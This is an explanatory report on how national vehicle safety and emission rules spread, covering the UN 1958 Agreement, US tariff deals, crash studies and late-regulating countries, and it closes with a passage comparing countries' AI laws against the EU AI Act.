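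Countries that use the UN system accept each other's approvals, so each new member makes the system more useful to the others. An approval that ten countries accept saves a manufacturer nine rounds of testing, and one that fifty accept saves forty-nine. The American system produces no approvals to recognise, so if Thailand adopted the American standards, Thai factories would gain no easier access to Canada or Mexico. A small regulator that accepts a UN approval can also rely on the authority that issued it to check the factory.

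Joining is easy because countries can choose which UN Regulations to apply. Japan could start with lamps and horns and leave crash tests for later, and Cambodia could join without changing any rules. A country could in principle copy FMVSS one standard at a time, but it would have to keep up with NHTSA's amendments on its own and would have no vote on them.

Having a vote on the rules is probably a smaller attraction than it looks. In March 2026, 35 of the 62 parties to the 1958 Agreement were present and voting on requirements for the bodies that audit manufacturers, all in favour, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *1958 Agreement* (2026). The EU votes for its 27 members, so about eight of those votes would have come from other parties. Most late adopters weren't using their vote. The vote matters more to Japan, which has the engineers to draft rules and a car industry to protect. South Korea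 and Australia may value it for similar reasons, though both were slow to accept the rules they could vote on.

Trade ties best explain which countries joined. Estonia, Latvia, Bulgaria and Lithuania all joined the Agreement between 1995 and 2002, before they became EU members. Türkiye joined in December 1995, the same month its customs union with the EU took effect. Canada's factories and buyers belong to one North American market, and Canadian rules follow the American ones. Where a country buys its cars matters as well as where it sells them. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29* reports that WP.29's secretariat and Japan had both encouraged Cambodia to take part in the forum. Japanese companies sell many of the cars in South-East Asia.

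The main difficulty for any explanation based on the treaty's attractions is that China and India did not join. They could have joined on the same easy terms as Japan, and both export cars. But their markets are large enough that foreign carmakers will go through local approval to sell there, so accepting foreign certificates would mean giving up bargaining power. Daniel Drezner's argument that market size decides who sets the rules fits these two countries well, but it fits the contest between Europe and the United States less well because their markets were of similar size. The design of the two systems and Europe's many neighbours seem to have decided that contest.

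Choosing late did help countries in one respect. By the time most late adopters chose their rules, carmakers had already paid to develop both American and UN versions of many models. Mexico could accept both at little cost because it didn't need to persuade any company to build a new version. A late adopter with small car sales could hardly have done this if neither version had existed.

### Trade deals that reopened the choice

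Since 2025 the United States has used tariffs to win recognition for its car rules. It has offered other governments lower duties on their exports in return for, among other things, admitting American cars without further changes or tests. Some of these governments had chosen other standards decades earlier.

Japan went furthest in carrying out such a promise. Under a framework agreed with Washington in July 2025, its transport ministry opened a new approval scheme on 16 February 2026. A car qualifies if it was made in the United States, has been certified under American procedures, and receives the transport minister's certification. It must also carry a mark on its rear and a note on its inspection certificate (MLex, *Japan creates fast-track approval for US-made cars under tariff pact*, 2026). Officials assess the American compliance documents instead of ordering new tests (Vimal, *Japan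 to streamline safety approval for US-built vehicles*, 2026). The dropped tests included those for exhaust emissions and noise (Jiji Press, *Japan Simplifies Import Procedures for U.S.-Made Vehicles*).

Japanese companies were among the first to use the scheme. Toyota (2026) began selling its American-built Tundra pickup and Highlander SUV in Tokyo on 2 April, and Honda announced that it would import two American-built models, the Acura Integra Type S and the Passport TrailSport Elite. The scheme gives these companies a cheap way to widen their range at home. It may do little for American brands, whose weak sales in Japan prompted the demand.

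South Korea had already accepted American-certified cars under its free trade agreement with the United States, but only up to 50,000 a year from each manufacturer. In November 2025 it agreed to remove the limit and to stop asking for emissions documents beyond those a company gives the American authorities. In the same agreement, the United States cut its tariff on Korean cars from 25% to 15%. S&P Global expected the deal to have no significant effect on its forecasts for car sales and production. Argentina, El Salvador, Guatemala and Switzerland also promised to accept American vehicle standards in the same round of agreements. Switzerland has belonged to the 1958 Agreement since 1973, so it promised to accept American standards alongside the UN rules it already had.

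These deals do less to make FMVSS a global default than they seem to. The Japanese and Korean concessions apply only to cars made in the United States, so a car built to the same standards in Mexico or Germany doesn't qualify. Neither government requires its own manufacturers to follow American standards. Toyota's Japanese factories still build to Japanese rules, which include the UN Regulations that Japan applies.

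The EU made a vaguer promise in a joint statement with the United States on 21 August 2025, which said that the two "intend to accept and provide mutual recognition to each other's standards" for cars. Noble, in *Here’s what reciprocal recognition of U.S., EU vehicle regulations could mean*, reported experts' view that this was an intention and not a commitment, and that nobody yet knew what it would involve. It could mean that a carmaker could sell the same car on both sides of the Atlantic after meeting only one set of rules, or, more narrowly, that the car would still have to meet both sets but regulators would accept each other's test results.

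The European Commission had seemed to favour the narrower version. In May 2025 it told campaigners that its safety and environmental standards were "not up for negotiation", according to ETSC's *EU–US trade agreement moves forward as safety groups urge vigilance* (2025). It said talks would cover only easier procedures, such as partly recognising test results where the two sides' requirements were identical. But Matt Blunt, who represents the three big Detroit carmakers in Washington, told Noble that the EU must fully accept American standards, tests and certifications.

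As far as is publicly known, neither side has since changed its approval rules to carry out the pledge. Doing so would be hard in the United States too, because the law requires every new car to meet FMVSS. NHTSA would have to write UN alternatives into its standards, or Congress would have to change the law. *Washington accentue la pression sur les règles de l’UE* (Tessier, 2026) reports that in August 2026, as part of a wider dispute, the American government was still pressing the EU to reduce trade barriers, including some that arise from its environmental and social rules.

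### Are American and European cars equally safe?

Mutual recognition is easiest to defend if both sets of rules produce equally safe cars. Researchers at the University of Michigan, Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden and institutes in France and Britain tested this with crash records. Their paper, *Comparing motor-vehicle crash risk of EU and US vehicles* (Flannagan, Bálint and colleagues, 2018), describes the study as the first published side-by-side comparison of its kind.

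Comparing death rates directly would mislead, because American and European drivers have different kinds of crash. The researchers wanted to know how a car built to one set of rules would protect people in the other region's crashes. They worked in four steps:

1. They collected detailed crash records from the United States, Britain, France and Germany, plus a sample from a wider European project. The records included the severity of the crash and the injuries that doctors had found.
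2. They made the records comparable. They kept only cars from model year 2003 or later, only front-seat occupants aged 13 or over, and only crashes in which someone was hurt and a vehicle needed towing. They also weighted the European records to resemble crashes across the whole EU.
3. They built separate statistical models for American-regulated and EU-regulated cars. Each model estimates an occupant's risk of serious or fatal injury from factors such as the change in speed, the direction of impact, the occupant's age and whether the occupant wore a seat belt.
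4. They ran both models on the same American crashes, and then both on the same European crashes.

The table gives the average estimated risk that an occupant would be seriously injured or killed. The last column gives the probability that this risk differs by no more than two percentage points between the two kinds of car, a margin the researchers chose only as an illustration.

| Type of crash | Whose crashes | American cars | EU cars | Probability that the difference is within two points |
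|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front and side | American | 3.5% | 2.3% | 59% |
| Front and side | European | 6.5% | 5.2% | 39% |
| Rollover | American | 7.1% | 12.8% | 17% |
| Rollover | European | 6.7% | 10.3% | 25% |

EU cars did better in front and side crashes, and American cars did better in rollovers. The pattern was the same in both regions' crashes, which counts against the common argument that each region's cars suit only its own roads. But the uncertainty is large, and the 95% interval for each of the four differences includes zero. Flannagan and colleagues deliberately avoided the usual significance test, since failing to detect a difference wouldn't have shown that the cars were equivalent. They left it to negotiators to decide how large a difference to tolerate.

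The link to regulation is weaker still, because buyers in one region may choose cars that go further beyond the legal minimum, and consumer crash ratings, which differ between the two regions, also influence design. Electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids, may have been more common in one fleet and so affected the rollover results. The study also covered only people inside cars.

The longer project report, *Comparing Motor-Vehicle Crash Risk of EU and US Vehicles* (Flannagan, Bálint and colleagues, 2015), also looked at equipment that helps drivers avoid crashes, and again found advantages on both sides. Driver-side mirrors built to EU rules reduced the risk of lane-change crashes more, while American headlamps made pedestrians easier to see. The Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, an American trade body, paid for the work. Its members stood to save money from mutual recognition,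 so a finding that the cars were equivalent would have suited them, but the results give little support for that conclusion.

### The dispute over recognition

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a Brussels group that campaigns for safer roads, is the most prominent opponent of recognition. ETSC's *Briefing on risks to the EU vehicle market and road safety* (2025) cites the Michigan–Chalmers work as finding EU cars 33% safer in common front and side crashes. That is about right for American crashes, but the gap is 20% for European crashes, which are the relevant ones if American cars come to Europe. The briefing also leaves out rollovers, where the estimated risk in European crashes was about 54% higher in EU cars than in American ones.

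ETSC's argument is stronger for people outside the car. The EU has had pedestrian protection rules since the mid-2000s, and the United States has none. The Michigan–Chalmers figures don't address this objection because they leave out pedestrians and cyclists. ETSC cites research showing that being hit by a pickup instead of a car raises a pedestrian's or cyclist's risk of serious injury by 90% and risk of death by almost 200%. Some American pickups already reach Europe through individual vehicle approval, an exemption meant for special cases such as cars modified for disabled drivers. Importers used it to bring in nearly 5,000 American-market RAM pickups in 2023, up from 1,800 in 2019.

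The two sets of rules have also moved apart since 2013, the last year the study covers. Since July 2024, the EU has required all new cars to have features such as automatic emergency braking, lane-keeping assistance and intelligent speed assistance, which warns drivers who exceed the limit. The EU expects its current package of rules to save more than 25,000 lives by 2038. American law requires few of these features. Carmakers fit some of them anyway, so the cars themselves probably differ less than the laws do.

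ETSC's comparison of road deaths is weaker evidence. Deaths fell by 16% in the EU after 2013 and rose by 25% in the United States, but ETSC accepts that vehicle rules are only one possible cause. Americans also drive much further than Europeans and buy larger vehicles, and many other safety rules would have allowed them to do both.

The main arguments for recognition are that it would lower costs and give buyers more choice. Adapting a model for the other market can add millions of dollars to its development. Recognition could save the industry hundreds of millions of dollars a year, according to Charette in *U.S., Europe and Canada Considering Recognizing Each Other’s Auto Standards*. Buyers could also get models that companies don't currently think are worth converting. Canadian car dealers want their government to accept European, Japanese and South Korean certification. They counted 64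 models that brands already present in Canada sell in Mexico but not in Canada. Most are small cars and SUVs, or commercial vehicles.

Canada's transport ministry replied that some European crash tests are less strict than its own, and that Canadian roads, speeds and larger vehicles require tougher ones. ETSC makes much the same argument from the European side, saying that the EU and the United States each developed standards to suit local traffic. Tim Reuss, who heads the dealers' association, asked how a car fit for a German motorway at over 200 kilometres an hour could be unsafe in Canada. The crash study gives his argument some support for frontal and side impacts but none for rollovers.

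Mexico has tried the open approach, which may have widened the choice of cars more than its government intended. Chinese brands, most of which import cars certified to UN rules, now account for roughly 20% of new car sales there, according to Noble. American officials worry that recognising UN rules would make it easier for the same companies to enter the United States, although tariffs and a ban on Chinese internet-connected cars would still hinder them.

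The Commission's narrower idea, accepting each other's test results where the requirements are already identical, avoids most of these objections. But it would save carmakers much less, because they would still have to redesign bumpers, lamps and bonnets wherever the rules differ.

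## Did countries that regulated cars late catch up, and what did buyers get meanwhile?

Many countries that were slow to regulate cars eventually adopted strict limits on exhaust emissions, and by 2008 a few were only about three years behind Europe. Far fewer have caught up on crash safety. Of the 170 countries whose laws the World Health Organization (WHO) reviewed for its *Global status report on road safety 2023*, 79 required none of the safety equipment on its list. Before their governments set rules, buyers in those countries often got a weaker version of a car that its maker built to stricter rules elsewhere, or an old model no longer sold in richer markets.

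### Whose emission limits other countries copied

Petrol engines give off carbon monoxide, unburnt hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides, which harm health and help form smog. The 1970 US Clean Air Act required carmakers to cut all three by 90% from the levels then allowed, by 1975 for carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons and by 1976 for nitrogen oxides. But the technology wasn't ready, and according to Saikawa the full set of limits did not apply until 1983.

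Japanese carmakers sold many cars in the United States, so they had to prepare for the American limits whatever their own government did. Japan tightened its rules soon after the United States wrote the first strict limits, and in 1978 it became the first to enforce such limits, five years before the United States.

Germany and Britain, which both exported many cars to the United States, proposed that Europe adopt the American limits. European governments at the time set their emission limits through the UN Economic Commission for Europe, the Geneva body that hosts WP.29. France, which exported few cars to the United States, vetoed the proposal there, and Europe set milder limits. Perkins and Neumayer describe how the German government pressed the European Community for stricter limits in the 1980s, when Germans were worried about acid rain, and how it had more support at home because German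 carmakers already built cars that met the American limits. The result was Euro 1, which came into force in 1992 and was roughly as strict as the first sets of American and Japanese limits. In practice, all three required a catalytic converter, a device that cleans the exhaust gas before it leaves the car.

Other governments therefore had three sets of limits to choose from, and most chose the European one. Many developing countries, including China and South Africa, copied the Euro limits, while Chile is one of the few that mainly followed the American ones. Perkins and Neumayer describe the Euro limits as the usual choice for countries outside North America and Japan that want to cut car pollution substantially.

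The dates partly explain this. Saikawa recorded when each country first adopted limits at least as strict as one of the three original sets. By 1976 only the United States and Japan had done so. By 2000, 46 countries had, and by 2009, 67 had, including 36 developing countries. Few governments other than Japan's were ready to act while the American rules were the only strict ones available. At least 21 countries first adopted such limits after 2000, when the EU was already applying Euro 3.

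It is less clear why late adopters preferred Europe's limits to America's. Both papers treat European and American limits of similar strictness as equivalent, so their results can't explain the preference. Meeting the EU's limits gave access to the markets of 15 countries, and later 27. Governments that already used UN Regulations for other parts of the car could also adopt matching emission limits from one of those Regulations. If France had accepted the American limits in the 1970s, late adopters might have had only one major set of limits to copy.

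The American law still had a large effect, because it pushed carmakers at home and abroad to develop the catalytic converter and its engine controls. Without these, neither Euro 1 nor the standards copied from it would have been practical. Countries that copied Euro 1 took their wording from Europe, but the earlier American law had mostly determined what carmakers could do.

### Did exports drive the catch-up?

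Saikawa tested whether the California effect, in which exporters that already meet a strict foreign rule lobby for the same rule at home, explains why so many governments adopted emission limits. She followed 129 countries from 1980 to 2000, counting each one once a year until it adopted strict limits and left the sample. Dropping countries after adoption loses little, because none had ever repealed its limits. She used a statistical model to estimate how a country's circumstances in one year affected its chance of adopting strict limits in the next.

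Saikawa measured export pressure by the share of a country's car exports that went to countries with strict limits, and by how easily foreign buyers could replace that country's cars with someone else's. The second score is low for a country that supplies a small part of a few markets and high for one that dominates several. She expected carmakers in low-scoring countries to fit catalytic converters to stand out from their rivals, and then to ask their own governments to make everyone else fit them.

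The results support both ideas. Her main estimate implies that a country sending all its car exports to places with strict limits had about six times the odds of adopting them in a given year as a country sending none. If the country sending none had a 1% chance, the other would have had nearly a 6% chance. Countries whose cars were easier to replace were also more likely to adopt the limits.

Saikawa found no measurable effect from foreign aid, which she used as a rough sign of outside pressure, or from pollution at home, which she had to estimate from carbon dioxide emissions. Governments were more likely to adopt the limits when more countries already had them and when their own country belonged to more international environmental organisations. Those two findings fit imitation and learning, and suggest that export pressure wasn't the whole explanation.

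China shows how the pressure worked. Until the early 1990s its carmakers produced almost entirely for Chinese buyers and exported a little to countries without limits. Foreign companies could enter only through joint ventures, and could own no more than half of them. As more countries adopted limits in the mid-1990s, the firms that had the technology lobbied for the European ones, according to Saikawa's interviews with managers, researchers and officials. Many domestic firms objected, but the government wanted cleaner air and a more advanced car industry, and it adopted the European limits in 2000. In Vietnam, a 2007 news article quoted by Saikawa said that local manufacturers could comply but "won't exert themselves unless the government forces them to".

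Perkins and Neumayer studied only up to 147 countries, all outside the EU and the rich world. They scored each country's 2008 limits from 0 (nothing as strict as Euro 1) to 4 (equivalent to Euro 4). They asked whether limits were stricter in countries that, over the previous five years, had exported more cars and parts to strict markets or received more investment from foreign carmakers.

Countries that exported more cars to strict markets tended to have stricter limits, as did countries that received more foreign investment. An increase in these exports of one standard deviation, a measure of how widely countries differ, raised the odds of having limits one step stricter by 90.2%. The same increase in foreign investment raised them by 44.7%. For a country with an even chance of having the stricter limits, that would mean about a 66% chance with the extra exports, or 59% with the extra investment.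 Countries that were open to trade and investment in general had no stricter limits than others, so what mattered was trade in cars with strict markets.

The investment result is much weaker than the export result. It disappeared when Perkins and Neumayer added general openness to the model, and it was absent from a second analysis that followed each country from 1993 to 2008 and so removed fixed differences between countries. The export effect remained in both tests. Perkins and Neumayer warn against reading much into the missing investment effect, because they had filled many gaps in their investment data with zeros. Their caution is fair, but the evidence for an investment effect still comes only from a comparison of countries at a single date.

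The export effect is also uncertain, because the evidence is correlational and the influence may run in both directions. Saikawa's second analysis, of trade between pairs of countries, found that car exports were roughly twice as high when both countries had strict limits as when only the exporter did. So governments may adopt the limits partly to win new exports. Both papers relate a country's rules to its trade in earlier years, which reduces this problem but may not remove it, because carmakers and ministries plan many years ahead.

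The counts also overstate the number of independent decisions. Adoption occurred in only about 1% of Saikawa's observations, so her estimates depend on a few dozen cases at most. Her 67 countries in 2009 include the 27 EU members, which had to adopt the limits. Many of the newer members adopted the Euro limits before joining, but probably in preparation for membership. Saikawa adjusted for EU membership, and Perkins and Neumayer excluded members and still found the export effect, so the EU can't account for all of it. But Bangladesh and Nepal adopted strict limits although they export hardly any cars.

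### How cheaper technology helped late adopters

Rules can spread without export pressure. Lovely and Popp (2011), in *Trade, technology, and the environment*, studied limits on sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides from coal-fired power stations, which nobody exports. Using patents to measure progress in pollution-control technology, they found that countries adopted limits at lower levels of income as the technology improved. Developing countries that were more open to trade also acted sooner, probably because they could buy the equipment more easily. An early regulator can therefore help late adopters by creating a market for the technology they will later need, even where it has no power to keep their products out.

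But the technology doesn't reach every country at the same speed. Dechezleprêtre, Neumayer and Perkins (2012), in *Environmental regulation and the cross-border diffusion of new technology*, followed patents for cutting car emissions in 72 countries between 1992 and 2007. Inventors patent abroad mainly where they expect to sell, so foreign patents are a reasonable sign of where a technology is going. The researchers found that a country received more patents from another country's inventors as the two countries' emission limits became more alike. Tightening limits attracted more foreign technology to countries that were behind the leaders, but not to countries already level with them.

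A late adopter that waits for the technology to arrive before writing a rule may wait longer than it needs to, because the rule helps attract the technology. It also faces a cost beyond the price of the car, because advanced engines and catalytic converters need cleaner fuel, and refineries rarely pay to produce it until a government requires them to.

### What carmakers sold where no rule applied

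Buyers in countries with weaker standards got some parts designed for stricter countries. Perkins and Neumayer explain that carmakers share engines across groups of countries and design them for the strictest country in the group, so an engine built for a Euro 3 market might also go into cars for a neighbour that required only Euro 1. Catalytic converters were different, because better ones cost a good deal more and a manufacturer can fit a cheaper one or none. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues say that carmakers typically built each version of a car to the limits of the country where they would sell it.

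Manufacturers did the same with safety equipment. WHO says they can "de-specify" new cars for countries with weak rules, leaving out life-saving equipment to cut costs. The clearest evidence comes from New Car Assessment Programmes (NCAPs), which buy cars, crash them and publish star ratings. Global NCAP, a London-based charity, supports these programmes and tests cars for countries that don't have one.

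In January 2014 Global NCAP published its first crash-test results for India, covering the entry-level versions of five popular small cars: the Suzuki-Maruti Alto 800, Tata Nano, Hyundai i10, Ford Figo and Volkswagen Polo. None had airbags, and all five earned zero stars for protecting adults in a frontal crash at 64 km/h. The bodies of the Figo and Polo held, but those of the Alto, Nano and i10 gave way, so airbags alone would not have protected the occupants of those three. Volkswagen stopped selling the Polo without airbags in India, and a version with two airbags earned four stars.

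The Polo illustrates divisibility. Redesigning a car's body for one country is expensive, so Indian buyers got a body as sound as the European one. Leaving out an airbag takes almost no design work and saves money on every car, so a company will do it, whichever country it entered first, unless the law requires the airbag or buyers notice.

The Nissan Tsuru was a version of a Sentra sold in the United States in the early 1990s. Nissan had long since replaced that car there but kept making it for Mexico, which did not yet require new cars to pass a crash test. In 2016 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, worked with Global NCAP and its Latin American counterpart to crash the Tsuru, Nissan's cheapest saloon in Mexico, into the Versa, its cheapest in the United States, with each car travelling at about 64 km/h. The Tsuru had no airbags and its cabin collapsed,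 and the crash would probably have killed its driver. The Versa's driver would probably have had minor injuries. Nissan announced just before the test that it would stop making the Tsuru in 2017.

In 2019 Global NCAP ran a similar test with pickups, crashing a new Nissan NP300 Hardbody, as sold in South Africa, into a used 2015 Nissan Navara from Europe. The driver of the new truck would probably have died, and the driver of the used one would probably have walked away. The Hardbody had airbags, but it was an older design than the Navara, and its cabin couldn't withstand the impact.

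In both cases Nissan kept selling an older design that it had already paid to develop. Late adopters can therefore end up with a default that early deployers have abandoned, and it may last for decades, as the Tsuru did.

These tests have limits as evidence. Global NCAP chooses which cars to test and often picks the cheapest version, even when buyers could have paid extra for airbags. It also runs its frontal test at a higher speed than the 56 km/h in the UN Regulation on frontal crashes, so a car with zero stars might still meet that Regulation. Some manufacturers also fitted more safety equipment than others in the same market. When Global NCAP tested five cars sold in South Africa in 2017, the results ranged from zero stars for a Chery QQ3 to four for a Toyota Etios.

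Brazil eventually required front airbags and antilock brakes in all new cars from 2014. India applied frontal and side crash tests to new models from October 2017 and to all new cars two years later. The United States had required airbags for the driver and front passenger in all new cars since the 1998 model year, so Brazilian buyers waited about sixteen years longer for the same guarantee, and Indian buyers more than twenty. India has since set up its own rating programme, the tenth worldwide according to the United Nations' *Improving global road safety* (2026).

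Ratings can work faster than laws, as the Polo showed, but only if buyers see them. WHO found that 87 countries reported having some kind of consumer crash-test programme, but only 25 of those reported publishing the results. In July 2026 the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration that commits governments to improving vehicle safety, including through ratings programmes, and to applying internationally agreed vehicle rules. According to Global NCAP's *WHO reports road safety progress as global leaders adopt new Declaration*, the vote was 162 to 1, with the United States against.

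### The cars that early deployers sold on

Many buyers in poorer countries never buy a new car. WHO cites a UN Environment Programme estimate that countries exported about 23 million used passenger vehicles between 2015 and 2020, 66% of them (around 15 million) to low- and middle-income countries. Africa received the largest share.

WHO calls these used-car exports a serious threat to road safety where importing countries don't regulate them. The concern is reasonable, since nobody may have checked the brakes, and some owners remove the catalytic converter to sell its metal. But a used car should be compared with the car the buyer would otherwise have had. It was built to the rules of the country where it was first sold, and in the 2019 test, the used European pickup protected its driver far better than the new South African one.

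Used cars also bring an early regulator's standards to countries that regulate late, with a delay equal to the age of the car. An importing government can shorten the delay by limiting that age, without writing any technical rules. Kenya, for example, bars imports of cars more than eight years old. Most of the cars it imports come from Japan, which has required electronic stability control on most new cars since the mid-2010s, so a used Japanese car entering Kenya in 2026 will nearly always have it, whether or not Kenyan law requires it.

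Of the 150 countries that reported some restriction on used-vehicle imports, only 61 required a safety inspection. Others relied on age limits alone, which don't show whether a particular car is still safe. The July 2026 declaration calls for controls on imports and exports of used vehicles, which would put some of the responsibility on the richer countries that sell them.

### How many countries now have safety rules for cars

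WHO's 2023 report covers national laws on five kinds of safety equipment as of 2022. Of the 170 countries counted, 35 required all five, 56 required one to four, and 79 required none. The table shows how closely these requirements follow income. Three countries whose income group WHO did not know appear only in the total.

| Countries whose law covers | High income (51) | Upper-middle income (43) | Lower-middle income (46) | Low income (27) | All (170) |
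|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat belts and their anchorages | 44 | 21 | 16 | 7 | 88 |
| Braking systems | 38 | 11 | 6 | 1 | 56 |
| Front and side impact | 39 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 52 |
| Electronic stability control | 39 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 49 |
| Pedestrian protection | 35 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 44 |
| Regular inspection of vehicles in use | 46 | 30 | 35 | 20 | 134 |

No low-income country had a law on crash protection, though 20 of the 27 required regular inspections. An inspector can check whether a car's seat belts work but can't strengthen its structure. Of the 35 countries with all five requirements, at least 26 must have been high-income, because only nine countries outside that group had a law on pedestrian protection, one of the five.

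By Saikawa's count, 67 countries had adopted strict emission limits by 2009, but in 2022 only 52 had a law on front and side impacts. The two counts come from different sources, but the gap is still surprising, since both are product rules and exporters face similar pressure under either. One possible reason is that smog affects everyone in a city, whereas a government may regard a car's strength as the buyer's own concern.

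It is hard to say whether the number of countries with safety rules is growing, because WHO has changed what it counts. In 2015 it reported that cars sold in 80% of countries failed to meet basic safety standards, according to the Global Road Safety Partnership's *Vehicles Sold in 80% of Countries Fail to Meet Safety Standards*. In 2018 it counted how many of eight priority UN standards each country applied, and found that 40 countries applied seven or eight and 124 applied one or none, according to ITS International's *Road death toll increasing in poor countries, says WHO report*. The fall from 40 countries in 2018 to 35 in 2023 therefore doesn't mean that any country repealed its rules.

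These counts measure how closely countries follow the UN's approach as well as how safe their cars are. In 2018 no country in the Americas applied seven or more of the eight standards, according to *New WHO Report highlights insufficient progress to tackle lack of safety* from the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), WHO's office for the region. That includes the United States and Canada, which have demanding crash rules of their own. The United States can't be among the 35 countries in the 2023 report either, because it has no pedestrian protection rule.

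WHO's *Global experts strengthen vehicle safety regulations, apply new road safety technologies* (June 2026) gives the latest figure, which is that around 40% of UN member states have no globally recognised vehicle safety standards. This probably repeats the 2023 result of 79 countries, or 41% of the UN's 193 members. The UN's February 2026 progress report still used the 2023 report as its benchmark, and WHO's July 2026 data updated the number of deaths but not the number of countries with vehicle rules.

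### How many deaths earlier rules might have prevented

Road deaths have fallen most where cars and roads have been regulated longest. The global road death rate fell by more than 30% between 1990 and 2023, with little of the improvement in lower-income countries, according to a *Lancet Public Health* study reported in AP's *Road deaths have declined globally since 1990 except in poorer countries* (2026). Low- and middle-income countries have around 60% of the world's vehicles and 92% of its road deaths, according to WHO's *Road traffic injuries* (2026). Car rules explain only part of this difference, because richer countries also have better roads, stricter policing and faster ambulances.

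Cars themselves still have a large effect on road safety. An NHTSA review concluded that better vehicle design and greater seat belt use cut American road deaths between 1960 and 2012 by as much as all other factors combined. *Effectiveness of road safety interventions*, which cites that review, predicts large gains if poorer countries widely adopt the same technologies.

*Estimated potential death and disability averted with vehicle safety interventions* (Antona-Makoshi, Muslim and colleagues, 2023) estimates how many fewer people would have died on the roads of the ten countries that then made up the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) if every vehicle had been equipped with each safety technology. About 108,000 people died on those countries' roads in 2019. For each technology, the study combines an estimate of how many vehicles already had it with earlier findings on how much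 it reduces the risk of death in each kind of crash. The table gives the results.

| If all vehicles or road users had | Estimated cut in road deaths | Range under other assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic stability control, with antilock brakes | 23.2% | 9.7% to 27.8% |
| Seat belts, properly worn | 11.3% | About 8% to 15% |
| Motorcycle helmets, properly worn | 8.0% | 3.3% to 12.9% |

Stability control and antilock brakes would prevent about 25,000 deaths a year, or between 10,000 and 30,000 under different assumptions. The rows can't be added together, because two technologies can save the same person. The estimate may also be too high. Most of the evidence on how well the equipment works comes from countries that regulate it, and devices may be less effective where nobody checks them. Antona-Makoshi and colleagues had data on the equipment fitted to new cars in only three of the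 ten countries. They also assumed that every vehicle has the technology. A law on new cars takes fifteen years or more to achieve that, because old cars stay on the road, so each year of delay in passing the law also delays most of the benefit.

The only global estimate is much rougher. David Ward, the former president of Global NCAP, told a UN hearing in 2026 that crashes had killed more than 30 million people in 25 years, and that the number would probably have been 25% to 30% lower if every vehicle had met best practice. That would be 7.5 to 9 million fewer deaths. Ward has campaigned for vehicle standards for years, and he gave no method. He also used the best cars available as his comparison, and a late adopter that copied the usual legal minimum would have saved fewer people.

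Even if countries that regulated late had promptly copied the rich countries' rules, those rules would have left out many of the people most at risk. ASEAN countries had about 63 million cars and 221 million motorcycles in 2019, and much of the estimated benefit of antilock brakes there would come from fitting them to motorcycles. Worldwide, occupants of cars and other light four-wheeled vehicles account for only 30% of road deaths, according to PAHO's *Despite notable progress, road safety remains urgent global issue* (2023). The early deployers wrote their first rules mainly for cars because their own citizens drove cars, and research had the same focus. *Effectiveness of road safety interventions* found plenty of evidence on protecting car occupants but large gaps for other vehicles and other road users. The number of motorcycles worldwide has more than tripled since 2011, according to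 iRAP's *WHO new data*, and riders now make up nearly a third of road deaths.

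## Which countries have copied the EU AI Act, and what did they change?

No country outside Europe has adopted the EU's AI Act whole. South Korea, Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Peru have passed rules that, like the Act, put heavier duties on riskier uses of AI, but each left out or weakened parts of it. Brazil's Senate passed a bill closer to the European model in December 2024, but the lower house still hadn't voted on it by October 2026. Canada's AI bill lapsed in January 2025. Many Europeans expected the Act to spread further, because dozens of countries had copied the EU's data protection laws, though that took decades.

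### How European privacy law spread

Sweden passed the first national data privacy law in 1973, and 172 countries had one by March 2025, according to Greenleaf's *172 countries with data privacy laws*. That is an average of 3.3 new countries a year, and 5.4 a year since 2020. *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives a lower total, probably because the two counts use different criteria.

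The EU passed a data protection directive in 1995 and replaced it in 2018 with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). By then, around 75 countries outside Europe had laws in the EU's style. Brazil, Thailand, China, Saudi Arabia and India have since brought in their first comprehensive privacy laws, and IAPP sees strong GDPR influence in each. Other governments rewrote older laws to match the GDPR. *Global data privacy laws 2025* (Greenleaf, 2025) counted only 12 countries passing a first law in 2023 and 2024, and concluded that revisions now matter more than new laws.

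In a 2012 paper that the legal blog barnoldlaw (2012) summarised, Greenleaf compared four data privacy standards to show that similar laws were copies. The two European ones were the 1995 directive and the Council of Europe's Convention 108, a treaty that countries outside Europe can join. The other two came from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and APEC, a group of Pacific economies. A rule found in all four could have come from anywhere, but one found only in the European pair probably came from Europe. Greenleaf looked for these European rules in laws passed elsewhere and concluded that Europe had been by far the stronger influence.

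In *Is the Brussels Effect Creating a New Legal Order*, Boshe and Goberna Caride found direct evidence of the GDPR's influence on several African governments. Mauritius's data protection office said the country had changed its law partly to comply with the GDPR. In Nigeria, officials are instructed to treat the GDPR, and European court rulings on it, as persuasive where Nigerian rules don't address an issue. Kenya's 2019 Act uses the GDPR's definition of personal data, as a Kenyan court pointed out.

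A Latin American privacy law can give people the right to see and correct the data that others hold about them without having copied that right from Europe. Guatemala, Nicaragua and Brazil put this right, called habeas data, into their constitutions between 1985 and 1988, years before the EU's 1995 data protection directive. It grew out of families' searches for relatives who had disappeared under military governments.

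Countries also had a practical reason to copy the EU's data protection law. The EU lets personal data flow freely to a country only if the European Commission decides that its protection is "adequate", meaning essentially equivalent to the EU's own. One study found that countries with such a decision had up to 14% more digital trade. Copying the AI Act brings no comparable reward, because a country's companies must still generally meet the Act's requirements to sell AI in the EU.

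### Seven countries compared

The table compares the EU's rules with the laws and bills of seven countries. Where a bill has not become law, it shows what the bill would have required.

| Place | Status | Risk categories | Who has duties | Maximum penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Binding law | Banned, high-risk, transparency duties; separate rules for general-purpose models | Mainly providers, with some duties on organisations using AI | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | In stages, February 2025 to August 2028 |
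| South Korea | Binding law | High-impact AI, generative AI and very large models | Companies that develop AI or offer services built on it | ₩30 million (about €21,000), with fines mostly on hold for at least a year | January 2026 |
| Japan | Law without enforceable duties on companies | None | Mainly the government; companies are expected to cooperate | None | In full from September 2025 |
| Vietnam | Binding law | High, medium and low | Developers, providers and organisations using AI | Left to government decree | March 2026; existing systems have until 2027 |
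| Kazakhstan | Binding law | High, medium and low, plus banned practices | Owners and operators of AI systems | Administrative fines | January 2026 |
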